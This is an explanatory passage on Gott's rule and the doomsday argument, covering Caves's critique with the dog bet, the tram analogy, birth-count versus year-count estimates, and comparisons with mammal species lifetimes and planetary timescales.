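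In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves (2000) gives the example of a woman on her 50th birthday. By Gott's rule, she has an even chance of living past 100 and a 1 in 3 chance of living past 150. An excited atom is a clearer case because its chance of decaying each minute is constant, so its age doesn't affect how much longer it will last. Gott's rule therefore contradicts the formula behind the table above, in which a species 200,000 years old has the same prospects as a new one facing the same rate.

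Caves also collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each of them an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live that long. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, reports that Gott refused and that all six dogs had since died.

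Gott replied that the rule applies to a random dog, or to all 24 together, but not to the oldest ones, which are special by definition. He expected the 95% range to be right for at least 22 of the 24 dogs. He would not use the rule at a wedding either, since the guests have come to see the marriage begin.

Both men are right about the dogs. The rule's usefulness for humanity depends on whether humanity is more like a dog picked at random or one whose age and breed are known. Gott accepts that records of past lifetimes give better predictions where they exist, and he would use them for a person or a president. He argues that no such records exist for intelligent species, so the rule may be the best guide available.

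The mathematical dispute is about a subtler point, which Gott explains with trams. A traveller arrives in a strange town where the trams are numbered from 1 upwards, and the first one she sees is number 100. If she had no idea how many trams to expect, she might reason that she was more likely to see a number as low as 100 if the fleet is small, and conclude that there is an even chance that it has fewer than 200 trams. But if she is in her home town, she must also consider where she was likely to be born. Towns with more trams tend to have more residents, so she was more likely to be born in one of them, and this cancels the evidence for a small fleet. In the same way, a long-lived species has more moments at which someone might ask how long it will last.

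Gott replies that the two effects cancel only for someone who already knows how town sizes are distributed. He calculates that for anyone else, there is still an even chance that the town has fewer than 200 trams. Caves finds that the rule works as a prediction if one assumes that the chance of a total duration T falls off as 1/T². Each tenfold longer range of durations is then a tenth as likely as the one before, and no particular length of time stands out. He concludes that the rule is the "best bet" when people can identify no relevant time scale, and a bad bet otherwise.

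Gott's rule does not use known time scales that bear on human survival, such as the rate at which astronomers have found that large asteroids hit the Earth, or the time since nuclear weapons appeared in 1945. It gives a risk of 1 in 2,000 per century today and would have given the same in 1900. It therefore cannot help to rank nuclear war against an asteroid impact, and its estimate would not reflect any sharp rise in danger during the past 80 years.

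Gott argued that the present is not special just because it is a time of discovery. Most people are born when the population is high, and since people make discoveries, most people live in inventive times. If some current invention were going to give humanity a billion-year future, almost everyone would be born after it, and being alive just as it appeared would be a very unlikely coincidence. This is a reason to doubt a very long future but no reason to doubt a short one, because a period of unusual danger may also be crowded and inventive.

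### Counting births instead of years

The estimate also depends on what people count. The doomsday argument, which is closely related to Gott's, uses a person's place in the order of all human births. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) assumes about 100 billion births so far and a current rate of 140 million a year. Another century at that rate would add 14 billion births, or 14% of the past total. By Gott's rule, the chance that humanity ends within that century is 1 − 1/1.14, or 12%. The paper's fuller model gives 13% for the 21st century.

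Counting years instead of births gave 1 in 2,000, nearly 250 times lower. Both calculations assume that the observer is typical, either among all years or among all births. These assumptions are very different because the population has grown so much.

These predictions also depend on who counts as human. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) uses a figure of about 50 billion births so far and notes that the exact number depends on how inclusive the definition is. With 50 billion, the chance of humanity ending within a century rises from 12% to 22%. The paper adds that the same person could do one analysis for *Homo sapiens* and another for the whole genus *Homo*. By Gott's rule, the genus, which is about 2 million years old, has a 97.5% chance of lasting at least another 51,000 years, ten times the lower limit for the species. But *Homo sapiens* is the only surviving species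 of *Homo*, so if it died out without leaving a successor species, the genus would end at the same time.

### How long other species last

Fossils provide a check that does not depend on when anyone lives. Gott puts the average lifetime of a mammal species at 2 million years. If species die out at a constant rate, 95% of the mammal species alive at any given moment should have between 50,000 and 7.4 million years left.

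| Basis of the estimate | Lower limit | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gott's rule, from the age of *Homo sapiens* | 5,100 years | 7.8 million years |
| Lifetimes of mammal species | 50,000 years | 7.4 million years |

Gott found the similarity of these ranges "sobering". The upper limits are close, but the lower ones differ tenfold, and the two methods rest on incompatible assumptions. The mammal range assumes that a species' age has no bearing on how much longer it will last, while Gott's rule bases its prediction entirely on age. The upper limits are close because the age of *Homo sapiens* happens to be about a tenth of the average lifespan of a mammal species.

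Human relatives fall within the same broad range. *Homo erectus* lasted about 1.6 million years and the Neanderthals about 300,000.

A mean lifespan of 2 million years for mammal species amounts to an extinction risk of about 1 in 20,000 per century, well below the upper limit on natural risk inferred from how long humanity has already survived. This figure could overstate or understate the risk to people. People should be harder to wipe out by natural means than most mammals, which live in one region and eat a limited range of foods, because people live on every continent and can store grain. But the fossil record doesn't reflect human-made risks such as nuclear war.

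Like Hawking, Gott wanted people to settle space soon, although he gave the species a far better chance of lasting 1,000 years on Earth than Hawking did. In 2007 he urged governments to set up a self-supporting colony on Mars within 45 years, because human spaceflight was then 45 years old and, by his rule, had an even chance of ending within another 45.

### The planet and the people on it

The predictions range from a century to a billion years mostly because they date different events. Rees's odds are about civilisation, Gott's range is about the human species, and the dates set by the Sun are about the planet. Hawking sometimes conflated these. *What the Late Stephen Hawking, Who Studied the Universe's Past, Said* (Meyer, 2018) reports his 2017 warning that President Trump's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement could push the Earth into becoming like Venus, at 250 degrees and with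 sulphuric acid for rain. That would end both humanity and the planet's habitability, but fossil fuels do not seem to contain enough carbon to cause it. The climate researcher Shawn Marshall told Live Science that he could see climate change causing extinction only through something like a nuclear war or the collapse of societies. In that case, humanity would die out while the planet was still habitable.

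Life as a whole is much harder to destroy than any one species. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* calculates that an outside catastrophe is highly unlikely to annihilate life on Earth in the next billion years. This estimate covers microbes deep in the rock as well as people, but not anything people might do to themselves. Even Gott's upper limit of 7.8 million years for humanity's survival is about 3% of the time until a supercontinent might make most land too hot for mammals.

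For humanity to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, the total risk of extinction would have to average less than about 1 in 14 million per century. The chance of a 10 km asteroid or comet hitting the Earth this century is higher, at about 1 in 3 million, though people might learn to prevent such an impact, or some might survive it.
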